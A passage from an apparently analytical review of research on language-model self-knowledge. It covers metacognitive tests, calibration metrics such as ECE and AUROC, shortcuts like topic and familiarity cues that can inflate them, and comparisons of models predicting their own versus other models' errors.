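Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman repeats a question from the baseline test without showing the model its earlier answer, tells the model that this answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered.

Any change in wording can change an answer, so Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt said that the response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score is the extra rate of change as a share of the largest possible increase:

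score = (change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 52% in the game, its score is 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1. The best models scored about 0.5.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked for these strategies on the multiple-choice questions in the models whose token probabilities were available. A model that anticipates its answer should often switch to the option it ranked second at baseline and still do better than chance on the questions it had got wrong. Its probabilities also shouldn't become more even, since this would suggest added noise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both the science and the factual questions.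 Grok 3 and Qwen 3 failed only the check for noise. According to the interim report, GPT-4.1 switched to its second choice in 57% of its changes on the science questions and 71% on the factual ones, while a random choice among the three remaining options would give 33%.

Even these models don't behave like a person who remembers or simulates an earlier answer. Picking at random among four options, with no idea what the earlier answer was, would change the answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answer much less often than that. The game is also only indirect evidence about error prediction, because a model can anticipate its answer without knowing whether it is right. GPT-4.1, one of the most successful models in the game, was weaker than GPT-4o in the interim report's analysis of delegation.

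### Keep or withdraw?

In Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, a model must make two choices after each answer. It first chooses to "keep" or "withdraw" the answer, and then chooses whether to bet that it was right. The battery has 524 items in six tasks, which cover learning made-up words, judging claims, social reasoning, attention, comparing numbers and seeking help. Cacioli gave each item once to 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

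The main measure is the *withdraw delta*:

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It has low confidence in 8 wrong and 4 right answers, medium confidence in 8 wrong and 24 right ones, and high confidence in the other 4 wrong and 52 right ones. Its withdraw delta depends on how cautious it is:

| The model withdraws | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Withdraw delta |
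|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0 |
| Low-confidence answers | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | +35 points |
| Low- and medium-confidence answers | 16 of 20 (80%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | +45 points |
| Everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 |

The AUROC of the underlying confidence is 0.775 in every row, so a delta of 0 isn't evidence that a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A positive delta is evidence that it can tell some of them apart.

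Cacioli distinguishes three profiles. Five models showed *blanket confidence*, keeping nearly all their answers whether right or wrong: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B. Only DeepSeek R1 showed *blanket withdrawal*, withdrawing 91% to 99% of its answers even though all its scored answers on four of the tasks were right. Eight models showed *selective sensitivity*, with an average delta of at least 15 points. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+39.4), Claude Haiku 4.5 (+31.6), GPT-5.4 (+27.9) and Gemma 3 12B (+21.0). The other six had no single profile across the tasks.

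The Gemini models probably had information that these choices didn't reveal. On Cacioli's MMLU questions, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones. Those questions were different, but the comparison suggests that stated confidence can sometimes reveal a signal that choices don't, the reverse of the argument for studying choices. The published sample items also assign no points to keeping or withdrawing an answer, so there is no right level of caution to compare the models with.

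The size of the deltas is less certain than the existence of the profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of +93 points on the number comparisons, but it made only two errors on those 88 items (97.7% accuracy). Its delta averaged about +26 over the other four tasks used for the measure. Moving the profile cutoffs by five points would reclassify about half of the models. Accuracy and withdraw delta look roughly independent, with a correlation of 0.16, although Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted. Cacioli warns that the keep-or-withdraw question may measure response style as much as monitoring.

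The help-seeking task does have payoffs, and the model chooses before answering. A correct direct answer earns full credit, an answer after a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of the items directly, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulating. But it was right about nine times in ten, and a hint is worthwhile only when the chance of being right without it is below one half, so answering almost everything directly was close to the best policy. DeepSeek R1 declined 98.6% of the items and scored 0.253, barely more than the 0.25 it would have scored by declining them all.

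### Acting on known weaknesses

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) examines whether 16 models can predict their performance on tasks that combine two subjects, and whether they use information about their weak subjects. Combined tasks are harder than their parts. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each part right and the errors are independent, it gets both right 49% of the time.

In the prediction test, each model rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that it would answer a combined task correctly. Wang measured the distance between the prediction and the result, then subtracted the corresponding distance for one of the subjects alone. On 112 tasks, this excess error ranged from 0.434 to 0.758 across the models. The measure may exaggerate the problem, because a model that correctly states a 50% chance of success is still 0.5 away from the result of any single attempt. The averages are stronger evidence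 of overconfidence, since every model had a mean confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%.

The second test used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different subjects. A model could answer a part itself, use a tool or defer to someone else. Wang counted a subject as weak for a model if, in an earlier test, the model's accuracy in that subject was below its own median. The *confident failure rate* is the share of weak-subject parts that the model answered by itself and got wrong.

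| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gets no information about its strengths | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores from the earlier test | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and instructions to act on them | 0.514 |
| An external program uses the scores to decide what to pass on | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that models partly know their strengths but fail to act on that knowledge, and that external rules work better than more self-knowledge. However, the fall to 0.143 partly results from how the rate is defined. The program hands off weak-subject parts, and the rate counts only those the model answered itself, so it would fall even if the recipient got every part wrong.

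The success rate of the whole system is a fairer test than the confident failure rate. The program cut the share of parts that models handled themselves from 89.8% to 45.7%, but the models would have got 38.7% of the delegated tasks right. If the outside help is always right, success rises from 42.6% to 75.3%. In a separate check, the help was right only about half the time, and Wang estimates that success would then rise from 37.3% to 47.5%. The rule therefore still helps, but much less than one would expect from the drop in the confident failure rate.

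The evidence that the models knew their weaknesses is also thin. Wang's main index of self-knowledge is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and when it doesn't. The index ignores the size of the bets, and it can't be negative even when the model is less accurate on the answers it bets on. The comparison between the first two conditions doesn't depend on that index, and there, telling the models how they had scored in each subject made no measurable difference to how often they went ahead and failed.

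### Confidence or caution?

A choice to answer depends on confidence and on a threshold, and the threshold can change while confidence stays the same. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, found that changing the size of the stakes changed people's bets about what they had seen, even when the images were equally visible. Most of the effect came from a shift in the criterion, which is signal detection theory's term for the threshold. In another experiment with people, reported in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, bets rose after losing streaks but confidence ratings did not.

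Language models' choices can also change without a matching change in confidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 grew more reluctant to accept coding contracts, but its predicted chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so Barkan and colleagues interpret the reluctance as risk aversion. Someone who saw only the choices would conclude that the model had lost far more confidence than it reported. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also separates a confidence signal from the threshold for abstaining, and reports that altering the signal inside a model changes how often it abstains.

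Models may also ignore the payoff. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of λ points for an error. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × λ > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, about 91% when it is 10 and about 99% when it is 100. The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test on which they made many errors. Explicit instructions to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

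The researchers then ignored the models' choices and applied the threshold to their stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more on that exam, this raised the average score of each of the ten models in the main results. GPT-5-nano's score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten scores were still below 0, the score a model would get by declining every question, so the stated confidences were still too high to be useful there.

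This insensitivity to the penalty is consistent with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, because the payoff of the coding contracts never changed. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models can also err in the other direction, by asking for help even when this is certain to lower their score.

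A model's different choices agree only weakly, if at all, about which questions are hard for it, which suggests that they don't all reflect the same confidence. *MIRROR* compared the size of a bet, skipping a question, choosing an easier one, calling a tool and hedging in free text. Across eight models, the average rank correlation between these measures ranged from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1. A model that seems unable to recognize its errors when offered a bet may therefore seem able to when offered the chance to skip.

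## Which shortcuts can raise the score without self-knowledge?

A stranger who looks at an exam paper can predict fairly well which questions a student will get wrong, using cues such as obscure names, long questions and advanced mathematics. A language model can use the same cues when it rates its own answers. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts correctness on a test without any information about what this particular model knows about the item. A model that relies on shortcuts may get a good ECE, Brier score or AUROC, so a good score alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

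### Base rates

The simplest cue is the type of test. Results on well-known tests are easy to find on the web, so a model may have learned that language models get about 85% of a certain type of science question right. If it states 85% every time, its confidence will match its accuracy, even though it hasn't judged any individual answer. This lowers the ECE, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because the confidence is the same for every answer. For this reason, Finlay and colleagues call ECE potentially misleading on its own.

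Training models to be calibrated can push them towards this behaviour. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), two training methods reached similarly low ECEs in most cases, but with few labelled examples the method that trained only on calibration had a worse AUROC. The paper suggests that this method captured only global trends, such as a confidence close to average accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that during standard reinforcement learning for calibration, the Brier score and ECE improved while the AUROC got worse. A better Brier score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model spots its errors better.

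Some models give nearly constant confidence without any such training. Michael and colleagues calculated how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty on their life-expectancy questions. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the real chance of success, and a slope of 1 means, roughly, that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3. Haiku's stated confidence averaged 80%, but it was right 53% of the time, so it wasn't relying on an accurate estimate of its overall success rate. The same nearly constant confidence would still look well calibrated on any test where Haiku got 80% right.

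A researcher can expose this shortcut by reporting AUROC or resolution alongside the ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found ECEs of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for a signal based on behavioural consensus and 0.037 for one from inside the model. These differences could be due to chance, but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. A researcher can also give the model a harder version of the same test and see whether its confidence falls.

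### Mixed topics

AUROC gives no credit for a base rate, but it does give credit for recognizing the topic. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 30 right. The model states 0.9 on every easy question and 0.3 on every hard one. With half a point for each tie, the pairs of right and wrong answers score as follows:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Points |
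|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | Hard set | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Hard set | Easy set | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 |
| Easy set | Easy set | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| Hard set | Hard set | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 |
| All | All | 9,600 | 7,800 |

The AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or about 0.81, and the ECE is 0. Within either set the AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The Brier score is 0.15, against 0.24 for stating 60% confidence for every answer, and withholding the less confident half of the answers raises accuracy from 60% to 90%. To get the ECE right, the model must state its actual success rate in each topic, but this AUROC requires only that it state higher confidence on the easier topic.

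Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled score as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the example, λ is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31, the score within groups is 0.5, and the score between groups is 6,300/6,600, or 0.95. With ten topics of equal size and similar accuracy, λ would be about 0.1, and the pooled AUROC would depend very little on how well the model judges answers within a topic.

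Pooling can even rank the wrong method first. Imagine another rater that ignores the topic but has some insight into individual answers. In both sets it gives high confidence to 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.70 in the easy set, in the hard set and overall. The topic rater has a higher pooled AUROC, 0.81, although it can't separate right from wrong answers within either set. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) avoids pooled AUROC as a headline figure because of such reversals. It relates them to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

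Real data can behave like the invented example. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, describe two programming tasks that a model attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each task its failure rate, without looking at the attempts, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.5 within each task. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined a certainty measure based on the scores a model gives to possible tokens. The measure's pooled AUROC was 0.799, but its AUROC between right and wrong attempts at the same question was only 0.583. About 99% of all pairs combined attempts at different questions, so these pairs almost completely determined the pooled figure.

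Comparing attempts at the same question is a severe test, though, because a prospective rating can at best give the model's success rate on the question, which is the same for every attempt and so yields an AUROC of 0.5. Bulut also predicted the outcomes of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers from the model's other attempts at the same problem, without reading the question or the answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.873. An AUROC of 0.87 is therefore possible with no information about the attempt being predicted, though the figure reflects which problems are hard for this model in particular as well as general difficulty.

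These examples don't involve stated confidence, so they show only how much a model could gain by recognizing topics. A model could use this shortcut on published tests. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' private test, a quarter of the questions are about facts that no model could know. Suppose a model recognizes these questions, guesses among the four options and states 25% confidence. Suppose also that it answers 90% of the other questions correctly and always states 90% confidence on them. Its skill score would be 0.41, higher than that of any tested model except Claude Opus 4.6.

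Scoring each topic separately controls for topic recognition. When Cacioli did this for six groups of exam subjects, the average AUROC stayed well above 0.5 in each. Recognizing the subject group can't explain those scores, but recognizing the subject could have raised them, because each group combined several subjects of different difficulty.

### Familiarity

Many factual questions are about a person, a place or a work. A model can base its confidence on how famous the subject is instead of whether it can recall the particular fact. Models usually answer questions about famous subjects more accurately, so this shortcut raises the AUROC on any test that mixes famous and obscure ones.

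Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, looked at this in a study of knowledge conflict, in which a model sees a document that contradicts what it learned in training, such as one that names the wrong director for a film. The model then reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer. The 200 questions were about the 100 most famous and the 100 least famous subjects in a larger dataset, measured by Wikipedia page views. Jeripity Venkata tested six models, two of them both with and without built-in reasoning.

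Confidence correlated with fame at 0.305 across all the questions, but at −0.005 among the obscure subjects, which the study calls the low-certainty tier. The models tended to give a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones, with no gradation within either group, much like the 0.9 and 0.3 in the mixed-topic example. Among the obscure subjects, confidence still correlated weakly with knowledge of the specific fact (r = 0.134), which accounted for about 2% of the variation in confidence. Jeripity Venkata counted a model as knowing the fact if it had answered the plain question correctly before it saw any document.

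The models differed in what their confidence followed over the whole set:

| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |

The contrast between 0.305 and −0.005 probably exaggerates how crudely models respond to fame. Page views vary much less among the 100 most obscure subjects than across both groups, and a narrower range weakens any correlation. The study also had no subjects of medium fame. The figure of 0.134 may be too low for ordinary questions, because a contradicting document can lower a model's confidence in a fact it would otherwise state correctly.

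Familiarity misleads models when a famous name is the wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions whose options differed in popularity. They were right 45% of the time when they chose an option of low popularity and 3% of the time when they chose a very popular one, but their confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59. It didn't rise with popularity, but it also didn't fall when the models were almost always wrong. When the right choice was "None of the above", they picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

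A researcher can control for familiarity by comparing right and wrong answers about equally famous subjects. Jeripity Venkata approximated this by analysing only the obscure subjects.

### What the question looks like

A question's length, vocabulary and format are also clues to its difficulty. Format is the easiest to exploit. A model that guesses on yes/no questions is right half the time, while a guess at an open question is almost always wrong, so higher confidence on yes/no questions raises the AUROC by itself. A model can pass some tests of self-knowledge just by reading the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, criticize a dataset called SelfAware because it asks models to recognize unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Its labels are the same for every model,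 regardless of what the model knows.

Moran and Whiting found signs that models rely on how a question looks. They scored each question on how readily 20 models said they could answer it and on how well the models did. The correlation between the two scores was 0.591 on general-knowledge questions and 0.431 on olympiad mathematics. When they kept only the questions on which the models disagreed, the correlations fell to 0.230 and 0.075, respectively. They conclude that on these questions, confidence follows length, vocabulary and perceived complexity more than real difficulty. Part of the fall is inevitable, because this selection leaves out the easiest and hardest questions, which weakens any correlation.

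Their comparison with simple classifiers is more direct. They asked a model 20 times whether it could solve each problem and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They also trained classifiers to predict the same model's success from simple features of the text, such as length and the number of digits. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Test and model | Model's own yeses | Question only | Question and the model's reasoning about its confidence | Question and answer |
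|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| Multi-subject exam, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Scientific code, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
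| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 |

On the first three tests, a classifier that saw only the question predicted errors at least as well as the model's own judgement. On the general knowledge test, the classifier could not predict whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, while GPT-4o itself scored 0.731. GPT-4o must have used something other than the classifier's simple features on that test, though it may have been how famous the subject was.

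Surface cues can also lower a score, because models sometimes misread them. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, for nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation, the models delegated more on the types of question they were better at. Together, the cues often predicted the models' choices at least as well as the models' earlier correctness did.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) used external difficulty ratings to adjust for question difficulty in 12 models. After the adjustment, stated confidence still helped predict which answers were right, but it raised the share of variation explained by only about one percentage point, on both a standard and a hard set of questions. Even good predictors explain little of the variation in single right-or-wrong outcomes, so the contribution is small but not zero.

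### What the answer looks like

After a model has answered, its text can also contain signs of an error, such as unusual length or words like "maybe", "guess" or "stuck". These cues can raise the AUROC of retrospective ratings, and the last column of the table gives a rough indication of how much. On scientific code, a classifier that read Llama's attempts reached 0.858, while the predictions Llama made before its attempts reached 0.590.

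A model that notices a "maybe" in its own answer and lowers its confidence rating doesn't need privileged access to itself, because anyone who reads the answer can see the hedge. This is true even though the hedge may well result from real uncertainty inside the model. There is less evidence that models do lower their ratings this way. In Moran and Whiting's experiment, the models wrote reasoning about their confidence before saying yes or no. On the first three tests, a classifier extracted more information from that reasoning than the yes or no contained, so the models were leaving useful cues unused.

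Answer length is a particular concern because it can also distort the grading, as Santilli and colleagues found. To test for cues in the answer, a researcher can cut each answer down to a bare name, number or letter before asking for the rating. If the AUROC stays the same, hedging and length weren't responsible for it. Shortening the answers doesn't stop a reasoning model from solving the problem again while rating the answer.

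### When is a shortcut good enough?

Someone who only wants to know which answers to check may not care where the confidence comes from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) acknowledges that lower confidence on difficult-looking questions may make a system more reliable even when it doesn't reflect self-knowledge. In the mixed-topic example, a company that has people check every answer rated 0.3 would review half of the answers and catch 70 of the 80 errors. Bulut also considers the difficulty signal useful for routing questions between models.

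The benefit disappears if the company's customers ask only about the hard topic. Every answer then has a confidence of 0.3, which doesn't distinguish the 30 right answers in each hundred from the 70 wrong ones. The shortcut also fails when the cue's link with accuracy changes. If customers start asking harder questions about the easy topic and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a model that relies on topic will still give a confidence of 0.9.

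Shortcuts are least useful for decisions about a single attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a fixed limit on computation. Using difficulty to choose which tasks got more computation worked better than stopping attempts that seemed likely to fail. Stopping early helped only if the predictor's AUROC within a task was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the setting. The early predictors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

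### Four controls

Researchers who want to claim that a model has self-knowledge need tests in which shortcuts don't raise the score. So do companies that expect their questions to change. Four controls require only the text of the questions and answers.

1. *Within-topic scores.* Count only the pairs in which the right and the wrong answer come from the same topic, and combine these pairs from all topics into one AUROC. The topic rater in the example gets 0.50 and its rival 0.70. Combining the pairs is safer than comparing a single model's separate AUROCs for each topic, which were too unstable in Cacioli's test.

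2. *Difficulty-matched items.* For each question the model gets wrong, find one it gets right with the same format, a similar length, an equally famous subject and the same difficulty rating from people. A rater that uses only these features will score about 0.5. The match must not include the model's own success rate on the question, since that is exactly what a prospective prediction should reflect. Ackerman's statistical adjustment is an alternative that keeps all the questions, but it can miss cues that nobody thought to measure.

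3. *A predictor that sees only the question.* Seo and colleagues used a small language model with 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. It had no access to Llama, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Any method should have to beat such a baseline. On the dataset with the score of 0.83, the baseline fell to 0.58 when the test questions came from topics missing from the training questions. A classifier that read Llama's hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70, so its lead over the baseline grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

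4. *Items the model reliably gets wrong.* Ask each question many times, keep those that the model misses every time, and match them with similar-looking questions that it always gets right. Then collect the confidence ratings in a fresh run. Questions with a famous wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, are a good source. Familiarity gives no help on these pairs, and neither does output consistency, because the model repeats itself on both kinds of question.

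The question-only predictor is the easiest of these controls to misread. It learns from thousands of the model's graded answers, while a model that states its confidence usually gets no such feedback, so losing to the predictor doesn't prove that the model lacks self-knowledge. A large language model might also beat the predictor without self-knowledge, because it knows far more about the world than a small one and may be better at judging which questions are difficult for everyone.

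Reliable errors have a different limitation. A model that learned something false in training may contain no information that could reveal the mistake, and then even perfect monitoring would fail. A low score on these items therefore doesn't rule out self-knowledge elsewhere, but a score clearly above 0.5 would be hard to explain by the shortcuts that the matching removes.

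## Does a model know more about its own errors than other models do?

Matching questions by topic, length and fame removes only the cues that a researcher thought to match. Another way to test for self-knowledge is to have a second model of similar ability predict the first model's errors, using the same questions and the same record of the first model's past results. Both models can use any shortcut in the questions, including those that nobody has noticed. If the first model has self-knowledge, it should still predict its own errors more accurately than the second model does.

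### What counts as privileged access

*Privileged access* is information a model has about itself that an outside observer of the same input lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from that behaviour.

A correct report about an internal state doesn't prove privileged access, because an outsider may be able to work out the same thing. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, had models judge their own temperature setting. The models could appear to introspect, but they were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging other models'. Song and colleagues therefore propose that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the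 same or less computation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem in a test where the prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Researchers compute from the model's hidden states how strongly it holds one of the two beliefs, sort the results into three groups, and ask the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the belief it had learned in training. A simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, so matching the model's accuracy didn't require access to its hidden states.

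Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Everything a model does uses its hidden states, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They also require *second-order computation*, which means that the model represents something about its own processing, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A mechanism that made a model report low confidence whenever several answers had similar probabilities would use information that outsiders lack, but it wouldn't need to represent that the model is guessing. We can't tell such a mechanism from real self-monitoring by the accuracy of the model's reports. Privileged access would still be valuable without second-order computation to someone who only wants to find errors.

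### Twenty models and a shared idea of difficulty

Moran and Whiting looked for information about a model's errors that only that model has. They gave 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge (SQuAD), multiple subjects (MMLU-Pro), legal reasoning (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH), olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) and scientific code (SciCode). Each model predicted whether it could answer each question correctly, writing a brief explanation and then yes or no. It attempted the question in a separate call.

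Two models can give different replies even if they have the same information. Suppose both rate the difficulty of questions identically on a scale from 1 to 10, but one says yes up to 8 and the other only up to 5. They disagree about every question between 5 and 8 only because one is more cautious, and the less cautious model is always the one that says yes. Moran and Whiting used this pattern to estimate how far the models shared a scale, using a method that allows for different levels of caution. A single shared factor accounted for 55% of the variation in confidence on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. The evidence for one scale is weaker on the legal questions, where the first factor accounted for 36% and a second for 31%. On mathematics and code, the data violated the method's assumptions.

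A shared scale isn't necessarily a fault, because the models' results were also similar. One factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in their success on SQuAD. If the same questions are hard for every model, a good confidence rating should reflect that, and less about each model's errors is specific to that model.

The more direct test, *pairwise calibration*, uses the differences between two models. When model A says it can answer a question and model B says it can't, A should do better than B if their replies reflect their own abilities. Write c for a model's reply (1 for yes, 0 for no) and r for its result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, then splits into four parts:

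cov(c_A − c_B, r_A − r_B) = cov(c_A, r_A) + cov(c_B, r_B) − cov(c_A, r_B) − cov(c_B, r_A)

The first two terms measure how well each model predicts its own errors, and the last two measure how well each predicts the other's. If both models only detect questions that are hard for all models, the terms cancel.

Moran and Whiting report a rank correlation, Kendall's τ (tau), between the difference in two models' confidence and the difference in their results. It is 1 if the differences in confidence always match the differences in results, and 0 if they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, which is very weak. For example, two models, A and B, might give different replies to 200 of 1,000 questions, with each saying yes to 100 of the 200. Where only A says yes, A alone is right on 12 questions, B alone is right on 8, and they have the same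 result on 80. If these numbers are reversed where only B says yes, and there is no pattern in the other 800 questions, τ is 0.038.

These averages were slightly higher than chance would produce. Moran and Whiting also shuffled the questions separately for each model while keeping each reply with its result. This preserves the first two terms of the equation and removes the last two. On every benchmark except MATH, the shuffled data had a clearly higher τ than the real data. In the real data, a model's yes or no must therefore have predicted another model's success almost as well as it predicted its own.

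A positive τ doesn't prove that A has private knowledge of its own errors. If B always says no and always fails, its replies and results never vary, so only cov(c_A, r_A) remains, and A can get a positive τ just by recognizing questions that are hard for every model. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

The shared idea of difficulty was not very accurate either. Its correlation with the models' success was lower on contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models said yes and between 10% and 90% were right. The correlation fell from 0.591 to 0.230 on SQuAD, from 0.376 to 0.189 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.209 to zero on MATH. These results concern what the models have in common, so they neither support nor rule out private knowledge. The paper reports 1,015 contested SQuAD questions, which must be a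 mistake because the sample had only 1,000.

Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own judgement with the consensus. They measured the model's own judgement as the share of 20 calls in which it answered yes, and the consensus as the average of one reply from each model. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the named model's errors.

| Benchmark and model | Own judgement | Consensus of models |
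|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

The consensus did better than the model's own judgement in six comparisons and practically tied in one. Averaging over different models gives the consensus an advantage because it cancels some of their individual mistakes. The comparison doesn't show whether a model's own judgement would add anything to the consensus. But for about the same number of calls, a user would generally have learned more from asking many models once each than from asking one model 20 times about itself.

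### Solving the problem while rating it

MATH was the exception, with an average τ of 0.072 and several pairs above 0.3. The signal remained when Moran and Whiting compared models of similar accuracy. It came from pairs of a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, which had a median τ of 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models showed no significant signal.

One possible reason is that the reasoning models tended to attempt a problem before saying yes or no. Moran and Whiting detected these attempts with a simple program that looked for five features: phrases such as "we get", mathematical notation, words such as "simplify", numbered steps, and a length of more than 120 words. The program counted a response as an attempt if it had at least three of these features. They had no labelled examples for measuring the program's accuracy, but they checked samples by hand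 and describe the difference between the two kinds of model as "not subtle".

Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends on the definition. Moran and Whiting exclude it because they want to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it. Someone who lifts a suitcase before saying whether they can lift it can answer reliably without knowing their own strength. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, by contrast, treats the benefit of such reasoning as a real improvement in calibration.

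A model's attempt at a problem contains information specific to that model, such as the step where it got stuck, and another model's attempt may go differently. But once the attempt is written down, anyone can read it. An outsider could also run the model on the problem with about the same amount of computation, so predicting an error by solving the problem first doesn't meet Song and colleagues' standard for introspection.

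If this explanation is right, and attempting a problem lets a reasoning model predict whether it will succeed, the replies of two reasoning models should also reflect differences in which problems they solve, but they did not. Perhaps both models solved so many of the problems that there were too few differences to measure.

### Learning from other models' records

Moran and Whiting's models had no record of their past results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B the same record to learn from. They trained both models on roughly 10,000 exam questions from MMLU, each labelled with whether a particular model had answered it correctly. Given only new questions, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Llama had no special knowledge of itself.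 But these two figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

Their AUROCs for two smaller models are more informative, since AUROC gives no credit for always predicting success. These predictions also used only the question:

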